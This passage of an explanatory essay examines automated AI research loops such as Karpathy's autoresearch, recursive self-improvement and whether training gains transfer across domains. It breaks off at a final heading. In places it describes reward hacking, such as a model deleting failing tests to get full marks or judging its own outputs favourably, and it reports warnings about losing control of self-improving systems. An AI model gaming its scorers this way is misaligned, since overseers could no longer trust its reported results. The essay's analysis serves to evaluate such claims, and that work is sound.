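# AI systems that run their own training experiments, and whether this could speed up generalisation across domains

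## The claim and the terms it needs

An automated research loop is a procedure in which an AI agent changes how a model is trained, runs the training, measures the result, and keeps or drops the change. An agent here means a language model that repeatedly uses tools to open files, write code, run it and read the output. Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI and now an independent researcher, released a small public example of such a loop, *autoresearch*, in March 2026.

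Karpathy's agent may edit only one file, a script that defines a small language model and the procedure for training it. The agent makes a change, such as a different model size or a different optimiser (the rule that adjusts the model after each batch of text), trains the model for exactly five minutes on one graphics processor, and checks a single number. If the number has improved, the agent keeps the edit and starts the next experiment from there. Otherwise, it discards the edit. It can run about twelve experiments an hour, or about a hundred in a night.

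The number is the validation bits per byte, a measure of how well the model predicts text that it did not train on:

$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{-\log_2 p(\text{text})}{\text{length of the text in bytes}}$$

Here *p* is the probability that the model gives to the text. A good model gives real text a high probability and so gets a low score. Dividing by the number of bytes, rather than the number of tokens (the word fragments the model processes), keeps scores comparable when an edit changes the model's vocabulary.

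Some people think that loops like this one, with better agents and far more computing power, would speed up AI progress across many fields at once. Agents would find a model's weaknesses and fix them through training, and the improved model would then be a better researcher. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, holds a version of this view. In its *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Marina Favaro and Jack Clark write that systems able to automate AI research would probably have skills that carry over to the rest of science. Sceptics answer that the gains would be limited to tasks a computer can score, that each domain needs its own expertise, or that computing power would run short.

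### How developers train a model

Training has two main stages. In pretraining, the model works through a very large body of text and at each point assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens. The training procedure then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the token that came next in the text a little more probable. The result, called a base model, can continue a text in almost any style, but it makes a poor assistant. It may well respond to a question with more questions, since lists of questions are common in its training text. Karpathy's loop covers only this stage, at a small scale.

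Post-training turns the base model into an assistant or an agent. Developers usually start with examples of the behaviour they want, then use reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a scorer marks each attempt, and the procedure shifts the weights to make attempts like the successful ones more likely. A task and its scorer together form a training environment, such as a program with a bug and a set of tests that pass once the bug is fixed. A model may get full marks without fixing the bug by deleting the failing tests. Researchers call exploiting the scorer in this way reward hacking.

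An agent can improve without changes to its weights, because much of what it can do depends on its harness, the code around the model that controls its search, memory, tools and checks. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, treats changes to the harness as the most concrete form of an agent rewriting itself, because both people and the agent can inspect and edit that code.

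A held-out test is an evaluation that the agent has not seen and the selection procedure has not used. The validation score in Karpathy's loop does not qualify. The model is not trained on the validation text, so it cannot simply memorise it, but the agent uses the score around a hundred times a night to decide which edits to keep. If all hundred edits were worthless and the scores varied only through normally distributed noise, the best score would still be about two and a half standard deviations better than the average, and someone who read only that score would mistake the difference for progress.

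### Self-improvement and recursive self-improvement

A system improves itself when it helps to produce a better version of itself. This self-improvement is recursive only if the improvements make the system better at producing further improvements. A hundred useful edits by one unchanged agent are therefore not recursive. Karpathy's loop also falls short of recursive self-improvement because the agent tunes a different and much smaller model than the one it runs on, as Kahn (2026) pointed out in *The Karpathy Loop*. For the loop to be recursive, the agent's discoveries would have to go into training the next agent's model, and that agent would have to be a better researcher as a result.

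The idea goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good's 1965 paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, Good argued, such a machine could design better machines, those could design better ones still, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. He called the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to explain how to keep it under control.

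Good's argument starts from a machine that already outperforms people at everything. The question now is how much feedback a weaker system could produce, which his argument leaves open. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, writes that the idea remained abstract and futuristic until recently, when AI systems became good enough at programming, mathematics and sustained, coherent work to make it plausible. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes the feedback as a process that can run through a whole research arrangement of agents, people, automated scorers and data centres, so it need not involve one program editing its own code. On that reading, a company can be the system that improves itself, though heavier use of AI inside the company does not show that this is happening.

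Several schemes now grade a system's progress. The most useful one here comes from *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026). The paper is about robots, but its four levels fit software just as well, and it specifies the evidence required to claim each level. The right-hand column applies the levels to a loop like Karpathy's.

| Level | What the evidence has to show | Example |
|---|---|---|
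| L0, task-local adaptation | Feedback changes the current attempt, and the change disappears at the reset | The agent repairs a crash in one experiment, then discards the edit, repair and all |
| L1, retained gain | The improvement persists in later, independent attempts | An edit that the agent kept still helps when someone trains the model again from scratch |
| L2, inherited process revision | The system revises part of its own improvement process, and later rounds work under the revision | The agent rewrites its research instructions and follows the new ones from then on |
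| L3, verified improver gain | The revised improver achieves more than the old one from the same start, with the same resources, on independent tests | The new instructions lead to better models than the old ones do, given the same script and the same number of runs |

In *autoresearch* as Karpathy released it, the human edits the instructions, so the loop can reach L1 at most. Published evidence for L3 is thin. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, reviewed 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursively self-improving. Of these, 26 claimed a better improvement procedure and 23 of those reported some related comparison, but only 4 compared an earlier and a later improver from identical starting points on equal budgets. The rest mostly don't show whether the improver got better or just had a better system to work on. Wu, Wen and colleagues (2026),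 in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI: A Survey*, similarly find that systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, improve how they produce later ones, but that no study has yet established reliably accelerating self-improvement.

### Three senses of generalisation

The two sides of the dispute often mean different things when they discuss whether gains "generalise". Broadly, the word means good performance on cases that played no part in training or selection, but those cases can be new in different ways.

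A solution generalises when it still works on unseen data from the same task. For example, an edit to Karpathy's script generalises if it also lowers the error on a new sample of similar text.

A research agent or method generalises when it works on new tasks. For example, an agent that tuned a language model can also tune a model that finds tumours in medical scans. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) makes a related distinction in robotics between same-task and across-task evaluation. It describes several protocols that cannot show improvement across tasks because they improve and evaluate a robot on the same task.

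A model generalises across domains when it improves in fields it was not trained on. For example, a model trained only on mathematics problems might start to write better legal briefs. The usual word for this is transfer.

An AI agent's research method can generalise across fields even if the models it trains do not. An excellent all-round researcher might produce only specialists, such as one model for protein structures and another for chip layouts, each useless at the other's job. Progress could still become broad that way, but in every field a person or an agent would have to find the data, build a scorer and pay for the runs. With strong transfer, training in a few convenient fields would improve performance in the others for little extra work or money. Much of the disagreement about speed is about which of these routes is possible. The proposal that agents build training environments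 for whatever a model does badly depends on the field-by-field route coming to need much less work and money.

### Five questions to ask of each case

The claim that automated experiments will spread gains quickly across domains is a chain of smaller claims, and people often treat evidence for one as evidence for all of them. Five questions help separate these claims.

1. *Can agents run the experiments unaided?* There are degrees of this. Chen, Wang and Qu separate loops in which a person reviews every change, loops in which an automatic signal guides the changes while people audit the outcome, and closed loops with no human review. Nearly all the work in their survey belongs to the middle group. People also choose the problem and write the scorer in most cases, which is easy to overlook when an agent has done everything in between. Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement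 and Automated AI Research and Development*, a paper from the research institute RAND, found no disclosed system that sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors.

2. *Are the gains real on held-out tests?* Often nobody has checked. Chen, Zhu and Zheng found that 60% of their 90 studies evaluated the final system on tasks that had played no part in selection. In a random sample that a human reader coded independently, the share was 45%. Fewer still repeated the whole loop to see whether the result was luck: 22% of the 90 audited two or more reruns, and 14% in the human-coded sample. The scorer needs the same scrutiny as the tasks. The same census cites a study in which a model's own judge accepted more and more of its outputs while accuracy on hidden questions did not move.

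3. *Do the gains reach other domains?* A fair test trains or selects in one field and measures in another that had no influence on the choices. Most loops start from a narrow base. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) counts 45 systems, of which 69% improve against a target that a machine can check, such as a test suite, an answer key or a numerical objective. Those targets come from many subjects, so "only coding" would be the wrong description. What the systems share is the format of the answer, and success on such targets is weak evidence about work where no quick check exists.

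4. *Does the improved system improve things faster?* This is the step from L2 to L3, and a higher final score does not settle it. A fixed agent with more time can also produce a higher final score, and so can a wider search by the original system. The comparison has to give the old and new improvers the same starting point and the same budget.

5. *Is there enough compute?* Karpathy's experiments take five minutes each. If a result only shows up in runs of five hours, the same processor manages one or two a night, however many ideas the agent has. This limit on research speed is the compute bottleneck. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) sets a demanding threshold for a loop that sustains itself: AI progress would have to accelerate even if neither computing power nor the number of human researchers grew. Better algorithms could get more research out of each chip,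 so a fixed stock of chips does not settle the matter on its own.

A favourable answer to one question doesn't guarantee a favourable answer to the next. Agents that run sound experiments without help, but whose gains don't transfer to other domains, would be a cheap and very good tuning service. If the gains do transfer but the improved systems are no quicker at finding further gains, progress would be broad but there would be no feedback to speed it up.

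The answers matter for catastrophic risk because safety work also takes time. Developers test for dangerous abilities, such as skilled hacking or help with biological weapons, and some tie their safeguards to thresholds on those tests. If gains stay in the fields where somebody built a scorer, developers at least know which fields to test. If training on code and mathematics also raises ability in biology, a model could become dangerous there before anyone has a suitable test or safeguard. Sarma and colleagues warn that gains could arrive faster than institutions can absorb them, and they note that frontier laboratories do not systematically report how much of their research AI systems carry out. Anthropic also warns that the rare misbehaviour of present models could compound as models build their successors, until people lose control of them. People inside the leading companies are among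 those asking about it. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), by Chan, Winter and colleagues, has Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic among its authors, alongside Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

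## The argument that models could train away their own weaknesses

The case for fast and broad gains starts from two weaknesses of present models. One is the lack of continual learning, the ability to pick up new skills during use and keep the old ones. A new bookkeeper who is corrected on Monday for matching a refund to the wrong invoice will usually get it right by Friday. A language model's weights stay fixed while people use it, so it keeps making the same mistake until someone adds a note to its harness or the developer trains a new version. Training the model a little every evening doesn't easily fix this, because networks tend to lose old skills as they learn new ones, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. According to Transformer's news article *Teaching AI to learn*, researchers have experimented with continual learning for decades, but only in models far smaller than commercial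 ones, and some evidence suggests that larger language models forget more.

The other weakness is poor sample efficiency, which means that models learn little from a given amount of data. The bookkeeper needs one or two corrections, while a model in reinforcement learning may need hundreds of attempts at each of many similar tasks. A working week usually provides only a few examples of any one mistake, so a system that needs thousands cannot learn on the job even if it never forgets anything.

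According to this argument, models might be able to fix their own weaknesses without a new learning algorithm if they learned two narrower skills: building training environments from their own experience and finding faults in training runs.

Suppose an agent keeps the books for many small firms and often mismatches refunds. It collects the failed cases from its logs and looks for what they have in common. It then writes a program that generates sets of accounts containing refunds, and a scorer that compares the model's matches with the correct ones. The developer's usual training procedure runs on these accounts while the agent watches for problems such as a scorer that rejects correct answers or an unstable run. If the trained model also does well on new accounts, the exercises go into the next version's training, and the agent moves on to the next failure.

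The procedure doesn't need a new architecture or optimiser, because it uses more labour instead of a better algorithm. Each lesson takes far more resources than it would for a human trainee, but a company can run as many copies of the agent as it has chips for. With enough lessons, the argument goes, the next model would have the skills that continual learning would have given it.

Training a model on its own weaknesses would work better for a developer than for an individual customer. A developer can pool the failures of a million users and train one new version on all of them. A single firm that wants its assistant to improve by next week has few examples, and it shares the model's weights with every other customer. Developers can keep a small set of extra weights for each customer, which is enough for modest changes, but a skill that takes a long training run may not fit in them.

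Recent history gives the argument some support. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) argues that better data explain much of what people usually credit to better algorithms. The essay allows a few exceptions, chiefly reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, but adds that even this depends on having the right datasets. Its claim is a practitioner's judgement rather than a measurement. If the essay is right, agents that could produce good training material would automate one of the main sources of progress.

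### Posing a problem and solving it

According to the argument, a model could write useful lessons on a task it cannot do, because choosing and posing a problem takes less expertise than solving it.

The clearest cases come from mathematics. In one puzzle, the setter secretly picks half of a list of 500 random 150-digit numbers and publishes their total. The solver has to find a selection from the list that adds up to that total, which no known method could do in a practical amount of time. Checking an answer takes only addition. A short program can generate many such puzzles, although its author could not solve one that somebody else had made. The bookkeeping exercises work similarly. The generator creates an invoice and then its refund, so it already has the correct match when it shuffles the records, and the model has to work backwards from the shuffled records.

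A model can also write a correct program for a calculation that it often gets wrong when it reasons in words. The program's output then serves as the answer key, and because the program doesn't change during training, the model cannot get a wrong answer accepted by arguing for it persuasively.

Proponents think a model could improve a great deal because it can identify a weakness before it can fix it, much as a student with a textbook notices what is confusing well before being able to clear it up. If an agent can turn such a confusion into a problem with a checkable answer, training on that problem improves its grasp of the subject, and it can then pose problems it could not have understood before. On this view, the model only needs to pose problems slightly beyond what it can already solve, without being an expert in advance, and it could repeat this process indefinitely.

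The argument requires that problems be easier to pose than to solve, and that answers can be checked reliably. The first condition is met much more often than the second. Anyone can ask for a plan to win back a shop's lost customers, but finding out whether the plan is good takes months of trying it in a real shop. Even in mathematics, where a computer can check proofs written in a formal language, a proof in English needs a competent reader. If the model acts as that reader, its training can reward whatever it already tends to accept, including its own errors.

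### What the builder has to know

Sceptics also expect developers to improve models over the next few years mainly by training them on one skill after another, and they agree that setting up a training environment is a narrow skill for someone who already knows the field. But they doubt that anyone can do it without knowing the field, except in the few domains where a simple number measures success.

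Real refunds may arrive minus a card fee, in another currency, or as one payment covering three invoices. Someone who builds a training environment without knowing about such cases will leave them out, and the model will get full marks on accounts that no real firm would produce. *TRACE* (2026), a method for training agents on particular missing capabilities, prompts a model to write an environment with automatically generated scenarios and a scorer. The prompt has slots for the target skill, what the agent currently does wrong, and what correct behaviour looks like. A good programmer could write the rest of the environment without knowing any accountancy, but would need that knowledge to describe correct behaviour.

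Proponents reply that the builder needs only enough knowledge to pose the next problem, and that it learns more with every round. For example, an agent that mishandles a refund with a fee learns that refunds can involve fees. This argument is convincing where mistakes surface quickly and show what the right answer was, as when the accounts are off by exactly the amount of the fee. It is less convincing for tasks like drafting a contract, where a mistake can go unnoticed for years, because until the mistake is found the agent can't use it to build the next exercise.

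*The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026), an essay that opens by warning of its own bombast, takes the objection further. Reed argues that nobody gets good at most things without practice, and that AI companies lack the data their models would need to practise most things. Better sample efficiency would not help, because in most cases the relevant data do not exist. Simulation would not help either, because the automated researchers could not judge success at tasks they do not yet understand, and because some of the data can only come from dealing with real markets, where nobody knows in advance what the participants want.

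Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* disagrees, though it expects the bottlenecks to slow things down. It argues that software progress means getting the same capabilities from less computing power and less data, so an acceleration would not depend on an ever-growing supply of data. It would still depend on better data, which Forethought notes developers now get partly by paying human experts to demonstrate tasks. Reed's point still holds where there are no data, since a method that needs a tenth as much still needs some. It is weaker for fields such as circuit design, where engineers already have simulators they trust.

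Even a builder who knows the field has to work out what the model should learn from a failure. The bookkeeping agent may have matched by amount when it should have matched by date, misread one bank's date format, or never received the right invoice. The first two errors call for different exercises, and a missing invoice calls for none. Sceptics doubt that picking the right lesson is one general skill, because what counts as right varies from field to field. Proponents think that setting priorities for learning is a general skill, which adapts as the learner comes to understand a new situation. Researchers could test this by letting the same agent choose exercises in several unfamiliar fields and comparing the resulting models with models trained on exercises chosen at random.

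Debugging also has a part that carries over between domains and a part that depends on knowing the field. Some faults look the same whatever the subject: a run becomes unstable, or a known mistake in a common software library spoils the scores. An agent could learn to catch these once and use the skill everywhere. It is harder to notice that a model has learned something that works only inside the environment. If the generator always gives a refund the number after its invoice, a model can match every pair by number without learning anything about refunds. The scores would be excellent, and only someone who knows how real firms number their documents would be suspicious. The University of Cambridge's *who evaluates the evaluator* (2026) describes the test as a ceiling on a self-improving agent, because the loop keeps only changes that raise the score, which leaves nothing to keep once the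 agent gets full marks. A held-out test made from real accounts would expose the matching by number, but somebody has to collect those accounts and establish the correct matches, which again takes knowledge of the field.

Even if an agent overcomes all of these obstacles, each skill will still take a lot of computing power to train for as long as models learn less from an example than people do. A developer might then be able to make its models good at any skill it chooses, but not at every skill. Gains might also end up spread over many systems. Training the first model to do bookkeeping is expensive, but other models can then delegate bookkeeping to it instead of learning the skill themselves. Sceptics who make this point still expect a very large growth in what AI systems can do collectively, but they don't expect a single model to have all of those abilities.

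### What environments cost, and how soon models could build them

In *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up*, an essay on the blog of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) discussed models that build their own environments as part of a wider argument about the pace of progress. Greenblatt was answering people who expected a sudden jump in ability because they thought companies had so far trained agents on poor environments and would progress much faster with good ones. Greenblatt argued that better environments had probably already driven a substantial part of the progress of late 2024 and 2025, so further improvements would continue the trend without accelerating it.

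One reply is that models will soon cross a threshold and start building high-quality environments for themselves, but Greenblatt saw no reason to expect a sharp threshold. Models can help people build mediocre environments before they can build good ones mostly alone, so the benefit should arrive gradually. He accepted that the feedback could in principle make progress faster than exponential, through the same mechanism as automating AI research in general, but he did not expect it to have much visible effect on overall progress.

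He also guessed how capable a model would have to be. Human engineers might need a few days to make a good new class of environments, so a model would have to succeed at least 80% of the time on tasks that take a person 24 hours of work. In September 2025 he guessed that models would reach this level in "maybe like 3 years", around 2028, and would help substantially before then. His remark that models would struggle to do the job mostly alone applied to the models of that autumn.

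The gradual arrival of these systems is a good argument against a sudden jump, but a weaker guide to how large the effect could eventually become. Greenblatt attributes the steady trend to exponentially growing effort. If spending on people and chips stopped growing at that rate, work by agents might keep the trend steady, and it could then matter a great deal without any visible acceleration.

According to the same essay, a billion dollars would buy ten million environments at $100 each, a million at $1,000, or a hundred thousand at $10,000. Redwood Research estimates in its essay that the computing for training on one hard software task costs roughly $10 to $1,000, assuming 100 to 1,000 attempts at ten cents to a dollar each. Greenblatt concludes that it could be reasonable to spend about as much on building an environment as on training with it.

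Training costs complicate the argument that models could train away their weaknesses. If building an environment costs as much as training a model in it, an agent that builds environments for free only halves the cost of each lesson. After that, lessons get cheaper only if computing power does or if the model needs fewer attempts. People build environments in batches, which makes the saving harder to calculate, but free labour would not remove the cost of training.

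### Three routes to a better model

Agents that run training experiments could make models better by three different routes, and the argument tends to run them together.

One approach is to cover domains one by one, as the bookkeeping agent does. This certainly makes the model better at bookkeeping, but it may not make it better at anything else. Some of the work may also need redoing, because Greenblatt expects improvements in generating data to carry over less well to models several years later than other algorithmic improvements do.

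An agent could find a training method that generalises better, changing how the model learns so that the same training examples help more with tasks they don't cover. One such method might teach the principle of matching payments from a tenth of the examples and also make the model better at tracing stock in a warehouse. The argument is meant to work without a discovery of this kind.

Training often succeeds despite mistakes in the code, data or scorers. If a scorer has been marking correct answers wrong, fixing it can immediately improve a model, perhaps in many domains. But the repair only recovers performance that the method should already have delivered, and each fault can be fixed only once.

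Only a better training method improves generalisation. Other changes can produce large gains, even in every domain, while leaving the model as dependent on practice as before. To tell the difference, researchers would have to give the old and new methods the same training tasks and budget, then test the resulting models in domains they weren't trained on.

The routes can also help each other. An agent might cover a few hundred domains, become a better researcher, and then find the better method. Sceptics find it odd to expect a basic discovery about learning from a system that still learns so inefficiently. It is possible, since a researcher can work out how to build an ability without having it, but it would require the deeper discovery that the argument was meant to do without.

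### A worked example of transfer

Some invented numbers show how much depends on transfer. Take a domain in which nobody trains the model, and call the distance between the model's score and an expert's score the gap. Suppose that each time the developer trains the model on some other domain, the gap closes by a share *t* of whatever remains. After *k* domains, the fraction of the original gap that is left is

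$$(1-t)^k$$

Halving the gap takes 14 domains if *t* is 0.05 and 69 if *t* is 0.01. If *t* is zero, the gap never changes, and the developer has to train every domain separately.

If each domain needs 10,000 environments at $1,000 each, the environments cost $10 million per domain, before the cost of training. Halving the gap in every untrained domain at once would then cost $140 million if *t* is 0.05 and $690 million if it is 0.01, provided that *t* is the same for all of them. With no transfer, each $10 million improves only the domain it is spent on, and a thousand domains cost $10 billion.

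The three routes change different parts of this sum. Covering more domains raises *k*, a better training method raises *t*, and a repair narrows the gap once.

There is no good reason for *t* to stay constant. The optimists suggest that a model with enough varied training may need less and less extra training for each new task, until a few examples are enough. In the formula, *t* would rise with *k*. If it starts at 0.01 and grows by 5% with each domain, the gap halves after 31 domains instead of 69. But *t* could just as well fall, because the early domains may teach whatever all the domains have in common and leave the later ones with little to add. If it starts at 0.05 and shrinks by 10% with each domain, about 60% of the gap remains however many domains the developer adds. For some pairs of domains *t* could even be negative, since new training can damage old skills.

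These two paths look alike at first, so a few early successes in transfer would not show which one a developer was on. The real values have to be measured.

### A model that designs its next exercises

One experiment has tested a small part of this argument. In *From Trainee to Trainer*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) had a model choose its own training material between rounds of reinforcement learning. The model was Qwen3-4B, a small open model with about four billion weights, and the task was a path-finding puzzle with several agents on a grid that has holes. The model has to write a route for each agent so that all of them reach their goals without colliding, falling into a hole or leaving the grid. An agent may wait a turn to let another pass.

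A program generates the puzzles on grids from 3×3 to 10×10. For each of the eight sizes, the model can set three numbers: the share of training puzzles that have this size, the fraction of squares that are holes, and the fraction of puzzles in which somebody has to wait. There are three rounds of 4,000 puzzles each. The first round uses random settings. Before each of the other two, the newly trained model takes a fixed validation test, reads a count of its failures by type and grid size, and writes the settings for the next round.

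All the training puzzles have two agents, while the final test has three, four or five. The table gives the percentage of valid solutions on that test.

| Model and training | 3 agents | 4 agents | 5 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before this training | 14.8 | 3.4 | 1.4 |
| Trained on random settings only | 40.4 | 26.7 | 15.1 |
| Settings chosen by the original, untrained model | 45.2 | 27.6 | 16.0 |
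| Settings chosen by the model in its current state | 51.7 | 33.1 | 18.7 |
| Kimi-K2.5, a large general model | 46.2 | 27.0 | 13.5 |

Most of the improvement came from ordinary reinforcement learning. On three agents, training on random settings accounted for about 26 of the 37 points gained, and self-chosen settings added the other 11.

The two middle rows of self-chosen settings differ only in which model chose them. The trained model's settings did better than its untrained original's on all three tests. The trained model allotted only 5% of the puzzles, and later 3%, to the largest grids, which it mostly failed, and moved practice towards 7×7 grids, which were at the edge of what it could manage. The untrained model started by dropping all grids of 7×7 or larger. Chen and colleagues conclude that learning the task also made the model better at diagnosing its remaining weaknesses. This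 is close to the evidence required for level L3, verified improver gain.

The paper reports single scores, with no repeated runs to show how much luck was involved. It also compares six versions of the information that the model reads before it chooses, and adopts the one that did best on the three-, four- and five-agent puzzles. The main result is reported on those same puzzles, so the puzzles used to test the loop were also used to design it.

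Chen and colleagues' results don't support their further claim that their model beats carefully designed curricula and much larger models at designing environments. The fixed configuration they compare it with is random, and the large models, including Kimi-K2.5, solve the puzzles but don't design environments. It is unknown how the small model would compare with a competent person setting the same 24 numbers.

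The experiment is relevant to whether a model can choose its own training tasks, but it does not address whether a model can build a training environment in an unfamiliar field. People wrote the puzzle generator, which uses an existing path-finding algorithm to supply correct answers. They also wrote the reward and the eight checks that a valid solution must pass, and they advised the model to master easy grids before hard ones. Puzzles with five agents are a harder version of the training task, so success on them is not evidence of transfer to another domain.

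The model's choice of settings was sensitive to the information it was given. When the researchers also gave it a full description of the training algorithm and its reward, the settings it chose produced only 38.8% valid solutions on three agents, slightly worse than random settings.

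## Autoresearch: an agent tuning one small training run

The path-finding model could choose only 24 numbers between rounds of training. The agent in Karpathy's *autoresearch* can change far more, though only within one script. It can also alter the model's architecture and the batch size, which is how much text the model processes between adjustments to its weights. The agent may not change a second file, which prepares the training text and computes the score.

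The score, validation bits per byte, also measures compression. Plain text takes eight bits per byte, so a model that scores 1.0 could in principle shrink it to an eighth of its size. Gains look small in these units. When the software company Red Hat (2026) left the loop running without human intervention, the agent tried 198 edits, kept 29 and improved the score by 2.3%.

Every experiment lasts five minutes on any machine, so a faster processor completes more training and produces a model that scores better. The loop therefore finds the best script for one processor, and Karpathy warns that people with different machines can't compare their results.

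### Where the 11% comes from

The best-known result comes from a longer run with a private version of the loop, in which the agent tuned a 12-layer language model. Fortune (2026) reported that the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 changes that improved training. Karpathy then applied the changes to a 24-layer model and entered it on the leaderboard of *nanochat* (2025), his project that supplied the training script.

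The leaderboard measures "Time to GPT-2", the hours that eight H100 processors need to train a model better than GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. Models are compared on CORE, a score that combines 22 tests such as multiple-choice science questions. According to nanochat's *Leaderboard* notes, the agent's edits cut the record from 2.02 hours to 1.80, or 11%. The launch command differed from the previous record's only in training the model on about 8% less text, so most of the saving seems to come from learning as much from less text, and the rest from faster processing.

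The edits still worked on the larger model, and gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026), which retells Karpathy's post, adds that their gains added up. At least two of the edits look more like repairs than discoveries. The Bitcoin Street Journal's *Karpathy reports 11% improvement in nanochat's leaderboard time via autoresearch* (2026) mentions that the attention mechanism, which lets the model draw on earlier tokens, was missing a scaling factor, and that a set of weights lacked the usual penalty for growing too large.

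A few days earlier, switching to a new training dataset had cut the record by 27%, from 2.76 hours to 2.02. A contributor found the dataset after Karpathy had tried several others without success. The agent in the public version of *autoresearch* could not have made this change, because the dataset is set in the file it may not edit.

### The best of a hundred useless edits

The lead of about two and a half standard deviations for the best of 100 useless edits comes from a short calculation. Scores vary even between identical scripts, because training involves random choices such as the starting weights. If the noise is normally distributed, the chance that at least one of *n* useless edits looks better than average by *z* standard deviations or more is

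$$1-\Phi(z)^n$$

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a single edit falls short of that lead. For 100 edits, the chance is 90% at two standard deviations and 46% at two and a half. The expected lead of the best edit is

$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} z\,n\,\varphi(z)\,\Phi(z)^{n-1}\,dz \approx 2.5 \quad \text{for } n=100$$

where φ is the normal density. With 700 edits it rises to about 3.1.

The loop would also keep several useless edits. If it keeps an edit whenever the score beats the best so far, useless edit number *i* is kept with probability 1/(*i*+1), because each of the *i*+1 runs so far is equally likely to have the best score. These probabilities add up to about four kept edits in 100 and five in 198. Red Hat's agent kept 29, so luck may explain some of them but not all.

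To correct for luck, someone has to train the winning version several more times with new random choices and ignore its original winning score. The average of *k* fresh runs has 1/√*k* the noise of a single run. With five fresh runs, a useless edit that first scored 2.5 standard deviations better will usually average within half a standard deviation of no improvement.

In Karpathy's records, seven runs of the 2.02-hour model with identical settings had CORE scores ranging from 0.2512 to 0.2677. Three scored below GPT-2's 0.2565. The best run nearly matched 0.2690, the average of five runs with the agent's edits, so a comparison of single runs could have hidden the whole improvement. The seven runs without the edits averaged 0.2571. If both models' scores vary equally, the two averages are about four standard errors apart, which is strong evidence that the edits helped.

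Repeat runs won't reveal that an edit helps only on the validation text. If that text happens to contain many recipes, an edit that helps with recipes will score well in every rerun. A held-out test is needed to catch this. Karpathy's check on the 24-layer model is close to one, because the agent had chosen its edits by their validation scores on a smaller model.

### Sixteen processors instead of one

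The developers of SkyPilot, an open-source tool for running jobs on cloud computers, gave an agent 16 processors for eight hours. It submitted about 910 experiments, and about 700 produced valid results. A single processor running 12 an hour would have finished 96 in that time. The score improved by 2.9%, from 1.003 to 0.974. That is not much more than Red Hat got from 198 experiments, though the two scores are only roughly comparable.

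| Experiments | What the agent mainly changed | Score afterwards | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 200 | Batch size, optimiser settings and other numbers | 0.981 | 0.022 |
| 200–420 | Width of the model | 0.977 | 0.004 |
| 420–560 | Settings for the wider model | 0.975 | 0.002 |
| 560–700 | Optimiser settings | 0.974 | 0.001 |
| 700–910 | Combinations of earlier settings | No clear change | Under 0.0001 per experiment |

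Three quarters of the gain came from the first 200 experiments. SkyPilot also reports that the agent reached its best score in 8 hours, nine times faster than the simulated 72 hours for a single processor. On those figures, the parallel search saved time but used nearly 80% more computing, 128 processor-hours instead of 72.

Some of the later gains may come from the hardware. Thirteen of the processors were H100s and three were slightly faster H200s, and identical scripts scored about 0.005 better on the H200s. The agent noticed this by itself and began to screen ideas on the H100s before confirming the best ones on the H200s. But the 0.975 in the table is an H200 score, and SkyPilot doesn't say which processor produced the earlier figures. If they came from H100s, the faster chip could account for all the gains after the first 420 experiments.

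The H200s complete about 9% more training steps in five minutes, and even that was enough to change which edits worked best. One setting for the end of training sometimes gave the best result on the H100s but was consistently beaten on the H200s. The problem is clearer with batch size, which SkyPilot's agent halved because more frequent adjustments help in a five-minute run. Karpathy, by contrast, had found that a 26-layer model needed twice the batch size he had tuned on 12 layers. A loop that tests edits only on short runs of small models will keep some that hurt in longer runs, so the successful move from 12 to 24 layers was far from guaranteed.

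SkyPilot says the parallel search improved the agent's strategy as well as its speed, because the agent could test six model widths at once and see the trend. But an agent with one processor could have run the same six tests one after another in half an hour. *FML-bench* (2026) compared six research agents on 18 machine-learning tasks and found that one with a simple strategy, keeping whatever improved the score, nearly matched the best of the more elaborate agents. Its analysis suggests that this strategy works where improvements are plentiful and that broader search helps where they are rare.

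### Recursive's three benchmarks

In June 2026, a company called Recursive reported results from a system that runs many lines of research at once and combines the promising ones. Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026) covers three benchmarks, including Karpathy's.

| Benchmark | Measure | Previous best | Recursive |
|---|---|---|---|
| *autoresearch* | Validation bits per byte after five minutes (lower is better) | 0.9372 | 0.9109 |
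| NanoGPT Speedrun | Seconds to train a small model to a fixed loss (lower is better) | 79.7 | 77.5 |
| SOL-ExecBench | Average efficiency of 235 low-level programs for graphics processors, with an estimated optimum of 1.0 (higher is better) | 0.699 | 0.754 |

The *autoresearch* baseline is demanding because it comes from *autoresearch@home*, a project in which several dozen people and hundreds of their agents worked on the same script. Recursive removed some minor reward hacks from the project's best solution, measured it with ten random seeds, and moved its own solution to the same type of processor before comparing the two. The company also tests its system's discoveries for reward hacking and luck before counting them as progress.

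The system also started from a basic model with none of Karpathy's refinements and improved the score from 1.059 to 0.9344, slightly better than the community's best. Recursive concedes that the system may not have rediscovered the techniques independently, because its language models may have already learned them.

Recursive chose the three benchmarks partly because they have clear measures, little noise and scorers it could protect against reward hacking. These conditions suit an automated loop unusually well. Even so, the gain was under 3% on the speedrun, which human competitors had already optimised.

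### Changing the settings or the way a model learns

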